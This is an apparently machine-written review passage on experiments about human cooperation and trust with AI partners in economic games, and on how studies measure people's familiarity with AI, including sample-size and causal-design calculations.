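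The chance of another round is what makes cooperation pay. Suppose Ana's partner will cooperate until she defects, and then defect for the rest of the game. If Ana always cooperates, she can expect 5 × 30 = 150 points. If she always defects, she can expect 37 points once and 17 in each of four more rounds, or 105. But her partner may be someone who always defects. In that case she gets 85 points by always defecting and 68 by trying cooperation once, because she earns nothing in the first round. If p is the chance that her partner is willing to cooperate, she does better by starting with cooperation when

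150p + 68(1 − p) > 105p + 85(1 − p),

which works out to p > 17/62, or about 27%. So a player needs only modest confidence in the AI to cooperate at the start.

The experiment had four groups:

- people who played GPT-5.2 without any chat;
- people who chatted with GPT-5.2 for up to three minutes before each game;
- people who chatted with GPT-5.2 for up to two minutes before every round;
- people who played another person and chatted before every round.

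| Group | People | Cooperation, all rounds | First round of each game | Last three games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 49% | 58% | 55% |
| AI, one chat per game | 72 | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| AI, chat every round | 54 | 85% | 89% | 83% |
| Human, chat every round | 54 | 76% | 83% | 80% |

One chat raised cooperation with the AI by 35 percentage points. Chatting before every round added less than one more point (p = 0.89).

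People had good reason to rely on GPT-5.2. In every group, it cooperated on its first move in at least 90% of games, and without chat it almost always punished a defection. When cooperation broke down in the games without chat, the human had defected first 99.6% of the time. In the chats before a game, GPT-5.2 nearly always announced how it would play, for example by promising to copy the other player's last move. People who chatted were therefore told its strategy at the start, while the others had to work it out from its moves.

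With chat before every round, people cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with a human (p = 0.051). In the last three games the gap was 3 points (p = 0.56), and the data are consistent with anything from 7 points less cooperation with the AI to 13 points more. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that the machine penalty disappears once people can communicate. That may be right, but the data from their last three games do not rule out a penalty as large as the one Dvorak and colleagues measured in one-shot games. They also had no group of people who played each other without chat, so they cannot show that there was a penalty without chat.

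### What people learned over the seven games

The published averages let readers compare the first four games with the last three. The opening moves are the most informative because they came before the AI had done anything in the current game.

| Group | All rounds, games 1–4 | All rounds, games 5–7 | Opening moves, games 1–4 | Opening moves, games 5–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 46% | 55% | 53% | 63% |
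| AI, one chat per game | 84% | 84% | 93% | 89% |
| AI, chat every round | 86% | 83% | 91% | 87% |
| Human, chat every round | 74% | 80% | 81% | 85% |

Without chat, people came to open with cooperation more often, by about 10 points. A rough calculation that treats each choice as independent gives a p-value of about 0.05, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain. In the groups that chatted with the AI, cooperation started so high that it had little room to rise, and it stayed level or fell slightly.

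Experience made up for only a little of the lack of chat. In the first four games, people without chat cooperated 38 points less than people with one chat per game. In the last three, the gap was still 29 points, although the people without chat had by then repeatedly seen GPT-5.2 open cooperatively.

Some of the rise in cooperation without chat may have nothing to do with AI. Cooperation between humans also rose, by 6 points, perhaps because players came to understand the game better. Separating the effect of practice from the effect of learning about the AI would again require pairs of people playing without chat.

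People who opened with defection late in the experiment may have doubted the AI or hoped to exploit it. Anwar and Georgalos did not ask players what they expected GPT-5.2 to do, and they call doing so the natural next step.

### A different human comparison, a different conclusion

In the March 2026 version of the study, Anwar and Georgalos drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same people's games with the AI. They wrote that people cooperate with AI but never learn to trust it as they trust each other. This version covered only the 126 people who chatted with GPT-5.2, and compared them with human pairs from an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler. In the last three games, the human pairs cooperated 94% of the time when they chatted once per game and 99% when they chatted every round, while cooperation with the AI was about 82%.

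When they later ran their own human pairs with chat every round, those pairs cooperated 80% of the time in the last three games, 19 points less than Dvorak and Fehrler's pairs. That gap is far larger than the one between humans and AI in the newer data. The October version explains that Dvorak and Fehrler's players sometimes saw a wrong signal of what their partner had done, but such errors should have made cooperation harder, so they cannot explain why those players cooperated more. Whether experience builds more cooperation between humans than with AI therefore depends heavily on which human pairs are used for comparison.

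The researchers evidently recruited the newer human pairs and the group without chat after the people who chatted with the AI, since the March version includes neither group. People who sign up at different times of year may differ, which could explain some of the 8-point gap between AI and human partners, but hardly a 35-point effect of chat.

The claim that people cooperate unconditionally with an AI but reciprocate with a human also needs caution. The researchers estimated which rule each player seemed to follow. With chat every round, they classed about 40% of people facing the AI as always cooperating, compared with 15% of those facing a human, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The rules are also hard to tell apart, because always cooperating looks the same as copying the partner's last move until a player defects, and only 16% of the rounds in that AI group came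 after a defection. In the March version, the estimated share of unconditional cooperators among the same people was just 12% in the last three games.

Players followed through on 94% to 98% of their statements that they would cooperate if the partner did, but on only half of their threats to punish a defection. These figures combine human and AI players, and GPT-5.2 stated about 478 of the 580 rules in the chats before a game, so the finding that players kept their promises mostly describes GPT-5.2.

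After the games, participants reported their age, gender, degree programme and year of study. Neither version reports an analysis of cooperation by any of these traits, or by earlier use of AI. The researchers have put their data in a public archive, so others could run these analyses, but the groups are small. Among the 54 people who played without chat, split evenly between women and men, an estimated gender gap in cooperation would have a standard error of about 9 points, so the experiment could reliably detect only a true gap of about 24 points or more.

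### Adjusting trust to a partner's record

It is easier to tell what people have learned from trust games with programmed partners than from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players react to each other. In *Humans Adjust Trust Based on Experience, AI Prefers Humans Regardless*, people played 50 rounds with partners presented as human or AI, some trustworthy and some not. Over time, people invested more in the trustworthy partners and less in the others. They adjusted even when they had a new partner every round, so they must have been learning about the kind of partner they were likely to meet as well as about individuals. ChatGPT-3.5, which played the same game as an investor, did not adjust and favoured partners labelled human, however they behaved.

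People may learn differently from an AI than from a human with the same record. Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, had 148 people play 20 rounds with each of six partners, whose pictures and labels marked them as human or AI. A program decided whether each partner repaid an investment, and participants did not know whether the chance of repayment was 25%, 50% or 75%. At first people invested equally often in humans and AI, but later they invested more often in the AI. They were also less likely to stop investing after an AI kept their money than after a human did.

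Tan and colleagues describe this with a model in which a player's expectation changes after each round:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (outcome − old expectation).

The outcome is 1 if the partner repays and 0 if not, and α is the learning rate, or how much a surprising outcome changes the player's expectation. As an invented example, suppose Ben expects a 60% chance of repayment and the partner keeps his money. His expectation falls to 0.60 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.60) = 0.42 if α is 0.3, but only to 0.54 if α is 0.1. In the fitted model, people had a lower learning rate after losses with AI than after losses with humans, but the rate did not differ significantly after successful rounds.

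The researchers call trust in AI more resilient, but it could also be less attentive. People sensibly gave up faster on human partners who rarely repaid. With AI partners, the repayment rate made no significant difference to how investment changed over time. A player who keeps investing in an AI that repays a quarter of the time has not learned much from experience. According to the model, people also chose more randomly when they faced an AI. Some may have treated it like a slot machine, dismissing losses as bad luck and seeing no reason to change their minds.

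Other results suggest that people do hold a breach of trust against an AI. *Intrinsic Honesty and Trust in AI* reports an online experiment in which people played three trust games with an AI partner. Trust was hard to restore after a breach, whether it had been high or low before. People may overlook individual losses over 20 rounds but take a betrayal seriously when they play only three games.

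Whether a partner is labelled human or AI seems to matter less when it keeps its commitments. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), an experiment that first appeared before ChatGPT, between 60% and 80% of participants committed to cooperate and then did so with both human and AI partners that kept their own commitments.

### Choosing between people and bots

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 people. In each round, a "selector" could keep 10 points or give them to one of two candidates, who then received 30 points and decided how many to return. Selectors could first ask both candidates a question, and they met a new pair every round. Some candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

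In the first experiment, the bots were not labeled. Bots returned 19 points on average and humans 11, so selectors could have earned more by looking for bots. The bots' messages were more than twice as long as the humans', and choosing the longer reply would have found a bot in 95% of the rounds that had one. Yet selectors chose bots and humans about equally often (41% and 45% of rounds). They expected about 14 points from bots and 13 from humans, underestimating bots and overestimating humans because they had attributed some of each group's behavior to the other.

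The second experiment labelled the candidates for some groups, and there the preference reversed.

| Labelled candidates | Chose a bot | Chose a human | Kept the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two rounds | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| Last five of ten rounds | 54% | 39% | 7% |

The bots went from 17 points behind to 15 points ahead. Each gap is only just significant (p = 0.038 and 0.045), but the relevant measure of learning is the 32-point change between them, which is about three times its standard error by a rough calculation from the published tests. A third experiment with 18 rounds showed the same reversal.

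Selectors avoided bots at first, even though in the first two rounds they expected slightly more from bots than from humans (13.7 points against 12.1, a difference that could be due to chance). They seem to have disliked choosing a bot, then overcome that dislike as they saw what bots returned. Surveys of stated trust could easily miss this change, because selectors never expected less from bots than from people.

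The participants were aged 18 to 76, with a median age of 33. The main tests compare averages for whole groups of players, so they do not show whether older people, women or frequent LLM users learned faster than others.

Choosing a bot in Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues' game shows behavioural trust, not cooperation, because people never had to repay a bot.

### From one reliable partner to AI in general

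In the games where people met a new AI partner each time, they applied what they had learned from earlier ones. They were right to, because the partners were very similar. The GPT-4o bots had different names and personalities but used the same model and rules, and every new opponent in Anwar and Georgalos' experiment was GPT-5.2 with the same instructions. Outside the laboratory, the next AI agent a person meets may come from another company and work for someone with opposing interests.

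How much a good experience with one AI agent should raise trust in another depends on how much agents vary. Suppose Ana believes that reliable agents always cooperate and unreliable ones cooperate half the time. She thinks it equally likely that 20% or 80% of agents are reliable, so she is initially 50% confident that any given agent is reliable. Her first AI partner then cooperates five times in a row. An unreliable agent would do that 1 time in 32, so Ana can now be 97% confident that this partner is reliable. Her confidence in a different agent should rise only to 67%, because she has still met just one. If she had known from the start that half of all agents were reliable, her confidence in a different agent should have stayed at 50%.

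Even the model's name is a poor guide to how an AI partner will behave. Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of partner, all GPT-4, and a student who had learned to rely on one would have known little about the others.

Reliability may also fail to produce cooperation in the first place, since a player can safely exploit a partner she expects to cooperate. Those students cooperated less with the partner that always kept its promises than with the fair-minded one, which occasionally broke them. The players studied by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues exploited an artificial agent more often than they exploited a human.

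People can also learn the wrong lessons from experience. The selectors who could not tell bots from humans formed mistaken views of both. *Playing Against the Machine* also cites research by Harrell and Traeger in which people treated others differently depending on how their earlier interactions with bots had gone.

### Giving people experience or training

General familiarity with LLMs builds up over months of ordinary use, with many systems and mostly without any conflict of interest. In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and Golino (2025) found that among 1,000 Americans, people with no direct experience of LLMs trusted them less than users did. As in the other surveys, trust may have led people to start using LLMs. To find out how use affects trust or cooperation, researchers have to randomly choose who gets access to an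 LLM, or at least who is encouraged to use one, and measure the outcome afterwards.

Among the studies considered here, *Train Yourself as an LLM* comes closest to testing the effect of experience with AI, though it randomised a lesson about LLMs rather than their use. The 141 people who took the tutorial scored 55.2 on AI literacy afterwards, compared with 51.4 for the 133 people in the control group. The difference of nearly 0.6 standard deviations is sizeable for one short lesson, but stated trust still fell in both groups. The study did not test whether people would give something up to cooperate with an AI.

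Conversations with an LLM can also change trust, but an experiment has to vary the conversation to show this. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants rated their general trust in AI before and after talking to an LLM that tried to change their views. Some were randomly assigned to read a warning about such persuasion before the conversation. Because everyone talked to the LLM, comparing the groups can show the effect of the warning but not of the conversation. A drop in everyone's trust could come from the conversation, its political content or answering the same question twice.

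Most of the games above lasted a single session, so they don't show whether people remember a reliable AI partner the next day. *Human-Algorithm Interaction in the Centipede Game* is a registered plan for an online experiment that would follow players over five days. In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to claim the larger share of a pot or pass. Passing makes the pot bigger but lets the other player claim the larger share. The experiment would assign players to different kinds of opponent and track how their strategies and beliefs change from day to day.

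## How to measure familiarity and its effect on cooperation

Researchers have used "familiarity" to mean both playing seven games against GPT-5.2 and reading about ChatGPT in a newspaper. These are different kinds of experience, so a finding that familiarity changes how people treat AI is hard to interpret without knowing which kind the researchers measured.

### Six kinds of familiarity

Studies have measured at least six different things:

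- Awareness means having heard of AI. *LLMs for health* (2026) asked participants "Have you ever heard of an AI chatbot?" and then whether they had used one.
- Frequency of use means how often or how long someone uses AI. *Relationship Between Generative AI Use and Life Satisfaction*, a survey of adults in Hong Kong, offered four answers, from no use to more than two hours a day.
- Self-rated knowledge is how well people think they understand or can use AI. The Hong Kong survey measured it with statements such as "I can skillfully use AI applications or products".
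- Tested knowledge is a score on a quiz with right and wrong answers.
- Technical training is a degree, course or job that taught someone how AI works.
- Experience with the partner at hand is what someone has seen a particular AI do, for instance in earlier rounds of a game.

One person can score high on some measures of familiarity and low on others. A retired engineer may have a computing degree but never have used ChatGPT, while someone else may use it every day without being able to explain how it works. The pooled studies of AI literacy found that self-rated and tested knowledge are almost unrelated.

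Different kinds of familiarity can also have opposite links with trust. Among the university students in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), those who used ChatGPT more often trusted it more, but those who said they understood LLMs better trusted it less. Averaging the two answers into one familiarity score might have hidden both links.

Different kinds of familiarity probably affect cooperation in different ways. A player who has experience with an AI partner learns what to expect from it. Using ChatGPT every day to write emails doesn't teach her this, but it may get her used to treating AI as a tool to which she owes nothing. That second effect is a guess, but if it exists, daily use could lower cooperation while experience with a reliable partner raises it.

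### A single question about frequency

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, measured familiarity by asking people a single question about how often they used "AI or LLMs" at work or in private. They recruited 1,160 people in the United Kingdom and 1,548 in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. Each sample was meant to represent its country's population.

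| Answer | UK, September 2025 | US, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 17.7% | 25.3% |
| A few days per week | 37.5% | 41.0% |
| Rarely | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| Never | 13.1% | 9.0% |

Answers about how often people use AI are hard to interpret. Someone who uses ChatGPT every Sunday has no obvious option to choose, and "every day" covers both a programmer who works with an AI agent for eight hours and a person who asks for one recipe. People may also disagree about what counts as AI, as they did in the 2020 American survey.

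The study was about social norms. British participants considered a dictator game, in which one player divides £10 and the other has no say. They rated how socially appropriate each of the 11 possible splits would be, and could earn 50p by matching the most common answer. Participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate whether a human or an LLM acting for a human made the decision. But they rated eight of the 11 splits as less appropriate when an LLM chose them, including every split that left the other player with less than half.

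The American participants judged how appropriate it was to reject offers in an ultimatum game, where a rejection by the second player leaves both with nothing. They considered it more appropriate to reject a generous offer from an LLM than one from a human, but no more appropriate to reject a stingy one. They objected no more to an LLM rejecting offers on someone's behalf than to a human doing so.

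These norms may help explain the machine penalty, since people may feel less obliged to a partner whose decisions they consider improper. However, the participants gave nothing up, and the published results compare humans with LLMs, not frequent users with infrequent ones. Anyone could use the public data to compare users by frequency, but the result would be imprecise. British participants rated the LLM's splits 0.11 lower than humans' splits on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, and only 152 of them had never used AI. A rough calculation from the published variances suggests that the study could reliably detect a difference in this gap between non-users and everyone else only if that difference was at least about 0.18, which is larger than the gap itself.

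### The studies side by side

The table compares this study with the main ones described earlier.

| Study | Population | Date | Familiarity measure | Outcome | Real stakes | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oksanen and colleagues | 1,077 US online workers | 2019 | Exposure to robots online, hands-on use, self-rated confidence | Imaginary money sent | No | Unclear |
| Horowitz and colleagues | 1,000 US adults | 2020 | Reported use plus two quiz questions | Support for AI technologies | No | No |
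| Dvorak and colleagues | About 2,900 UK adults | 2023 | Ever used ChatGPT | Choices in five games | Yes | Yes |
| Bazazi and colleagues | 402 UK adults | 2023 | Comfort with technology, devices owned | One-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas | Yes | Yes, with fictitious partners |
| Gillespie and colleagues | 48,340 adults in 47 countries | 2024–25 | Frequency of use, AI training | Stated trust | No | No |
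| NORC | About 1,100–1,200 US adults per poll | 2025 | Frequency of use | Stated trust | No | No |
| Tully and colleagues | Students and online samples | Published 2025 | Tested knowledge | Receptivity | No | In some studies |
| Alruwaili and colleagues | 400 adults | Published 2025 | Self-rated familiarity | Confidence in AI | No | In one question |
| Jiang, Yang and colleagues | 30 LLM users aged 18–29 | Published 2025 | Frequency of use | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | Label only |
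| Niszczota and Antoniou | 1,153 UK and 1,505 US adults after exclusions | 2025 | Frequency of use | Judgements of what is appropriate | Bonus for matching others' answers | Yes |
| Fu and colleagues | 78 people at a Japanese university | Published 2026 | Frequency of ChatGPT use | Bargaining offers and acceptances | Yes | Yes |
| Anwar and Georgalos | 234 people | 2026 | Seven games with GPT-5.2 | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | Only with chat |

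Three of these studies, by Dvorak, by Jiang and Yang, and by Fu and their colleagues, combined paid choices, a human comparison and a question about earlier use of LLMs. Only the Dvorak study was large, and its question did not separate people who had tried ChatGPT once from daily users. None of the paid games in the table included a test of what players knew about AI.

### Reported use and logged use

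People may not remember how often they use AI. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Emily McKinley and colleagues collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 students and 455 members of the public. AI sites accounted for 1% of the students' visits and 0.44% of the public's. The team also asked the public sample how often they used AI, and the answers correlated only moderately with the browsing data.

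Even moderate errors in reported use can make a real effect look much smaller. Suppose actual use correlates at 0.30 with cooperation and at 0.50 with reported use, and the errors in people's reports are unrelated to cooperation. Reported use will then correlate with cooperation at only 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15.

People may remember how often they use a chatbot better than what they do with it. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared survey answers from 24 people with 24 donated ChatGPT histories. The survey group reported about 2.5 more sessions a week than the histories contained, a modest gap. But paragraph-length prompts were 54 percentage points more common in the survey answers than in the histories, which contained far more one-line prompts. The histories also covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with two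 in the survey. Voncken did not link the answers to the histories, so some of these gaps may reflect differences between the two groups of volunteers rather than faulty memory.

Logs can also misstate how much each person uses an AI system. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) found that teachers in Sierra Leone reported using a chatbot more than its logs showed. But 40% said they had lent their phones to other teachers who wanted to use the chatbot. One teacher's log may therefore include questions from colleagues who, according to the logs, never used it.

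A log usually covers one device or one service, so a researcher who wants to know how familiar people are with LLMs in general needs a questionnaire as well as a log. Pew Research Center (2025) tracked web browsing on people's registered devices and warned that its data excluded apps and could miss work devices. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, collected ChatGPT histories from 408 Prolific workers, of whom 76.5% also used another AI service more than once a month.

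Frequent users could also distort an online experiment by having a chatbot answer for them. Sehgal and colleagues matched the histories with 712,930 Prolific submissions and found that ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions. The odds that it had contributed roughly doubled with each standard deviation of daily ChatGPT use. Researchers might therefore mistake some of ChatGPT's choices for those of frequent users, though at 1% the effect on most studies should be small.

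### Whether a trust score means the same in every group

Trust questions can mislead even when people answer honestly. Niszczota and Antoniou also asked participants how far they trusted LLMs to make accurate decisions. Three of the five possible answers were that they trusted LLMs less than, as much as or more than humans. Two people who trust LLMs equally could answer differently if one had more faith in human judgement. If older people trust other people more than younger people do, they could score lower on trust in LLMs even if both groups trust LLMs equally.

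A simple model describes what has to be equal for a fair comparison:

answer = starting point + slope × trust + error.

The starting point is the average answer that someone with zero trust would give, and the slope is how much the answer rises with each unit of trust. Suppose older and younger people trust AI equally, but older people avoid the top of any scale, which lowers their starting point by 0.3. Their average score will also be 0.3 lower, which a researcher could mistake for an age gap in trust. Researchers need both the starting point and the slope to be the same in each group to compare average trust, but they need only equal slopes to compare how strongly trust is linked to something else.

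Researchers need to ask several questions about trust to check whether any one of them works differently for different groups. If older people score lower on one question than their answers to the others would predict, that question probably works differently for them. Researchers can also have everyone rate the same short description of an AI system to see whether some groups rate it lower.

### Attitudes and contributions in a group game

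A trust scale would not measure cooperation even if it worked equally well for everyone. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) measured both trust and cooperation in a public goods game, which is like a Prisoner's Dilemma for groups. Its 236 participants played in groups of three people and one bot, which the researchers labelled as a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players.

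A player got back 1.5 / 4 = 0.375 tokens for each token she contributed, so she earned more by keeping it. But each contributed token returned 1.5 tokens to the group, so the group earned the most if everyone contributed everything.

Contributions averaged about 40 tokens and were almost the same under both labels, at 0.4 tokens lower with the AI label (90% confidence interval: 3.75 lower to 2.95 higher). Players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the AI had done, and most of their partners were human. Mutzner and colleagues call the two conditions equivalent because the data rule out a gap of 5 tokens, but the AI label could still have lowered contributions by 3.75 tokens, or about 9%. The true margin of error is probably wider, because the analysis treated the three people in each group as independent when they were reacting to each other.

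After the games, the 122 people in the AI condition answered questions about the AI. Those who trusted it more had contributed more, by 7.33 tokens for each point on the trust score (p = 0.006). Those who were more accepting of AI had contributed less, by 5.76 tokens per point (p = 0.001).

Both of these attitudes sound favourable to AI, but one predicted higher contributions and the other predicted lower ones. A researcher who measured only attitudes would miss this difference. Suppose each attitude caused the difference in contributions that it predicted, and a training course raised both attitudes by one point. A survey would show that people had become clearly more positive about AI, but their contributions would rise by only 7.33 − 5.76 = 1.57 tokens. A course that raised only acceptance would reduce contributions.

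The negative result for acceptance is hard to explain. Mutzner and colleagues say that aversion to algorithms can reduce contributions, but in their study people who accepted AI less contributed more. Their list of survey topics does not include acceptance, so it is unclear what the score measured. The model seems to have included both trust and acceptance. If so, the figure compares people with the same level of trust, and acceptance on its own might have shown a weaker link or none. Participants also answered the survey after playing, so people in generous groups may have reported more trust because the game had gone well. The contributions went to two other humans as well as the AI, so they do not measure cooperation with AI alone.

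### Online panels and the people missing from them

Many of these studies recruit through websites like Prolific, whose members use AI more than the general public does. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 people on Prolific in December 2025, matched to the British population by age, gender and region. They found that 92.7% had used an LLM, and cite two other British surveys in which the figure was 40% in 2025 and 58% in 2026. Their published percentages imply that 68% of their whole sample used LLMs at least weekly, compared with 35% in the 2026 survey. Different wording may explain some of the gap, but matching a sample on age and gender does not make it typical in its use of AI.

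Other Prolific samples show the same pattern. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) found that 85% of 960 American participants had used ChatGPT, and warned that its sample's familiarity with generative AI was unlikely to be nationally representative. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 500 Prolific workers without selecting for AI use, and 63% reported using ChatGPT at least weekly and 32% at least daily.

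Recruitment can even create a link between familiarity and cooperation that does not exist in the population. Suppose that half of all people like technology, half like helping strangers, and the two traits are unrelated. A research panel consists of everyone with at least one of these traits. Everyone on the panel who doesn't like technology must like helping strangers, because they had no other reason to join, but only half of those who like technology do. People who are less familiar with AI would therefore look more cooperative in this panel, even though familiarity has no effect.

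A lack of variety also weakens real links, which statisticians call range restriction. If r is the correlation in the population and u is the spread of familiarity in the sample divided by its spread in the population, the correlation in the sample is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If the correlation is 0.30 in the population and the sample's spread in familiarity is 40% of normal, the expected correlation in the sample is 0.12 / √(1 − 0.09 + 0.0144), or about 0.12. The formula assumes that the relationship is linear with the same scatter everywhere, and that recruitment depended only on familiarity. A study needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, but about 500 to detect one of 0.12.

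This problem arises in practice with the 30 frequent users in the experiment by Jiang, Yang and colleagues. If their answers are scored on the same scale as the British answers in the norm study, from 0 for "never" to 3 for "every day", they are spread a little over half as widely as the British ones. A true correlation of 0.30 would then shrink to about 0.17, far too small to detect with 30 people. The slope is how much cooperation changes with each step of familiarity, and on average it stays the same when the range is narrow. Researchers who compare samples should therefore report slopes as well as correlations.

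### The same question about a different AI

In early 2023, people who said they had used ChatGPT meant a chatbot that had been public for a few months at most. By late 2026, the same answer could refer to several generations of models, some of which carry out tasks on their own. A person who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would still answer "yes", even if she had never used anything like the models that served as partners in later experiments. Enock and Margetts similarly note that some older surveys of attitudes to AI captured views of other technologies, such as face recognition, and probably do not apply to LLMs.

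The group of people who answer "no" has also changed. Nearly half of the participants in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues had used ChatGPT, so non-users were still the majority. In the British survey of December 2025, only about 7% had never used an LLM, and some of them may have been avoiding AI on principle. If non-users cooperated less with AI in 2025 than in 2023, this could be because many of the more open-minded ones had become users.

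Researchers can limit both problems by recording which models people have used, when they started and when they last used one. Enock and Margetts asked how long people had been using LLMs, and 56% of those who used them at least weekly had started more than a year earlier.

### Cause and effect

Most surveys that link familiarity with trust treat familiarity as the cause. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' use of generative AI, instead modelled trust as a cause of use. As with the surveys described earlier, the correlation alone cannot show which causal direction is right.

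Following the same people over time lets researchers see what changes after people start using AI. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) measured how much programming students trusted GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that writes code. After their first use of it in the study, 49% trusted it more and 17% trusted it less. After extended use, 39% trusted it more and 37% trusted it less. A one-time survey would have missed this pattern. But the students were also learning to program, which may have changed their view of Copilot's code, so using Copilot may not have caused all of the change.

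### When adjusting for familiarity changes the question

Researchers often compare older and younger people after adjusting for how much they use AI. The adjustment seems to make the comparison fairer, but it can change what the result means. Consider an invented population in which:

- 80% of 30-year-olds and 40% of 60-year-olds use AI regularly;
- regular use raises cooperation with AI by 10 points;
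- being 60 rather than 30 raises it by 6 points for other reasons.

Older people lose 0.40 × 10 = 4 points because fewer of them use AI regularly, so overall they cooperate 6 − 4 = 2 points more than younger people. The difference after adjusting for regular use is 6 points, and both figures are correct. A company that wants to know how its older customers will treat an AI agent needs the 2-point figure, because it reflects how much older people actually use AI. The 6-point figure is an estimate of how the two age groups would differ if they used AI equally.

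The adjusted figure is also easier to get wrong. A 60-year-old who uses AI every day is more unusual for her age than a 30-year-old who does, and she may be exceptionally curious. If curious people are also more cooperative, researchers who compare daily users of both ages will mistake some of the effect of curiosity for an effect of age. To avoid this, they would have to measure curiosity and anything else that affects both AI use and cooperation.

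To estimate the effect of familiarity, however, researchers should adjust for age, because age can affect both familiarity and cooperation. One regression can therefore rarely be used to estimate both the effect of familiarity and the overall effect of age. In the 2020 American survey by Horowitz and colleagues, the model that linked familiarity with support for self-driving cars also included age. Its estimate for age leaves out any effect that age has through familiarity, so the overall age gap could be larger.

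### How many people a study needs

Suppose that each participant makes one choice, to cooperate or defect, with either a human or an AI partner. About half of them cooperate, and the true machine penalty is 5 points. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the penalty has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. With n people facing each kind of partner, the standard error is √(0.25/n + 0.25/n), so

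n = 2.8² × 0.5 / 0.05² = 1,568.

The study needs about 3,100 people in total. To test whether the penalty is 5 points larger among people who rarely use AI than among frequent users, the researcher has to estimate four cooperation rates instead of two. The standard error becomes √(4 × 0.25/n), where n is the number of people in each group. This gives n = 2.8² / 0.05² = 3,136, or about 12,500 people in total. If the penalties differ by only 2.5 points, she needs about 50,000.

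These figures assume groups of equal size. In the American sample of the norm study, 9% had never used AI. In a sample like that, a researcher would need about 38,000 people to detect a difference of 5 points between the penalties of non-users and users. If she recruited equal numbers of both, she would need less than half as many people.

Having each person play with both a human and an AI requires even fewer participants, although it makes the contrast between the two obvious. If a person's two choices correlate at 0.50, about 3,100 people are enough to detect a 5-point difference in penalties between two groups of equal size. Of the paid-game experiments in the table, only the one by Dvorak and colleagues comes close to this size.

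### Encouraging people to use AI

Researchers can randomly choose who gets an offer to use an LLM, such as a free subscription with weekly reminders, and later have everyone play the same paid game. They randomize the offer because they cannot make people use an LLM for months or stop others from using one. Random assignment rules out reverse causation, because how people feel about AI does not affect who gets the offer.

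Suppose that 30% of people without the offer become regular users, compared with 50% of those with it, and that 50% and 52% cooperate with an AI partner. Comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not, regular use rises by 20 points and cooperation by 2. In every 100 people, the offer turned 20 into regular users and produced two extra cooperators. If those two were among the 20, then

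effect of regular use = 2 / 20 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

Comparing regular users with everyone else would not give this answer, because people who choose to use AI may already differ in how they treat it. The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- Chance alone decided who got the offer, and people did not drop out of the two groups for different reasons.
- The offer changed cooperation only by turning people into regular users. This would fail if the gift made people grateful to AI companies, or if those who would have used AI regularly anyway switched to a better model and began to treat AI differently.
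- The offer did not put anyone off regular use.
- One person's offer did not affect anyone else. The teachers in Sierra Leone who lent out their phones would have broken this assumption, because colleagues without the offer could have used the chatbot too.

The 10 points apply only to people whose AI use changed because of the offer. People who already used AI every day might have reacted differently when they started, and people who would refuse even a free subscription might also react differently.

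The design also needs a large sample. Detecting a 2-point rise in cooperation takes about 19,600 people making one choice each. Testing whether regular use changes how people treat AI in particular would also require giving some participants human partners, and detecting a 2-point change in the machine penalty would take about 78,000 people. Several choices per person and a stronger offer would reduce these numbers. If the offer raised regular use by 40 points instead of 20, and the effect on people who became regular users because of it was still 10 points, cooperation would rise by 4 points and the study would need a quarter as many people.

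A strong offer requires participants who do not yet use AI, and few such people remain on sites like Prolific. Researchers could recruit them by post or through community centres. They could also pay a random half of regular users to stop using AI for a month, though the effect of stopping may not mirror the effect of starting.
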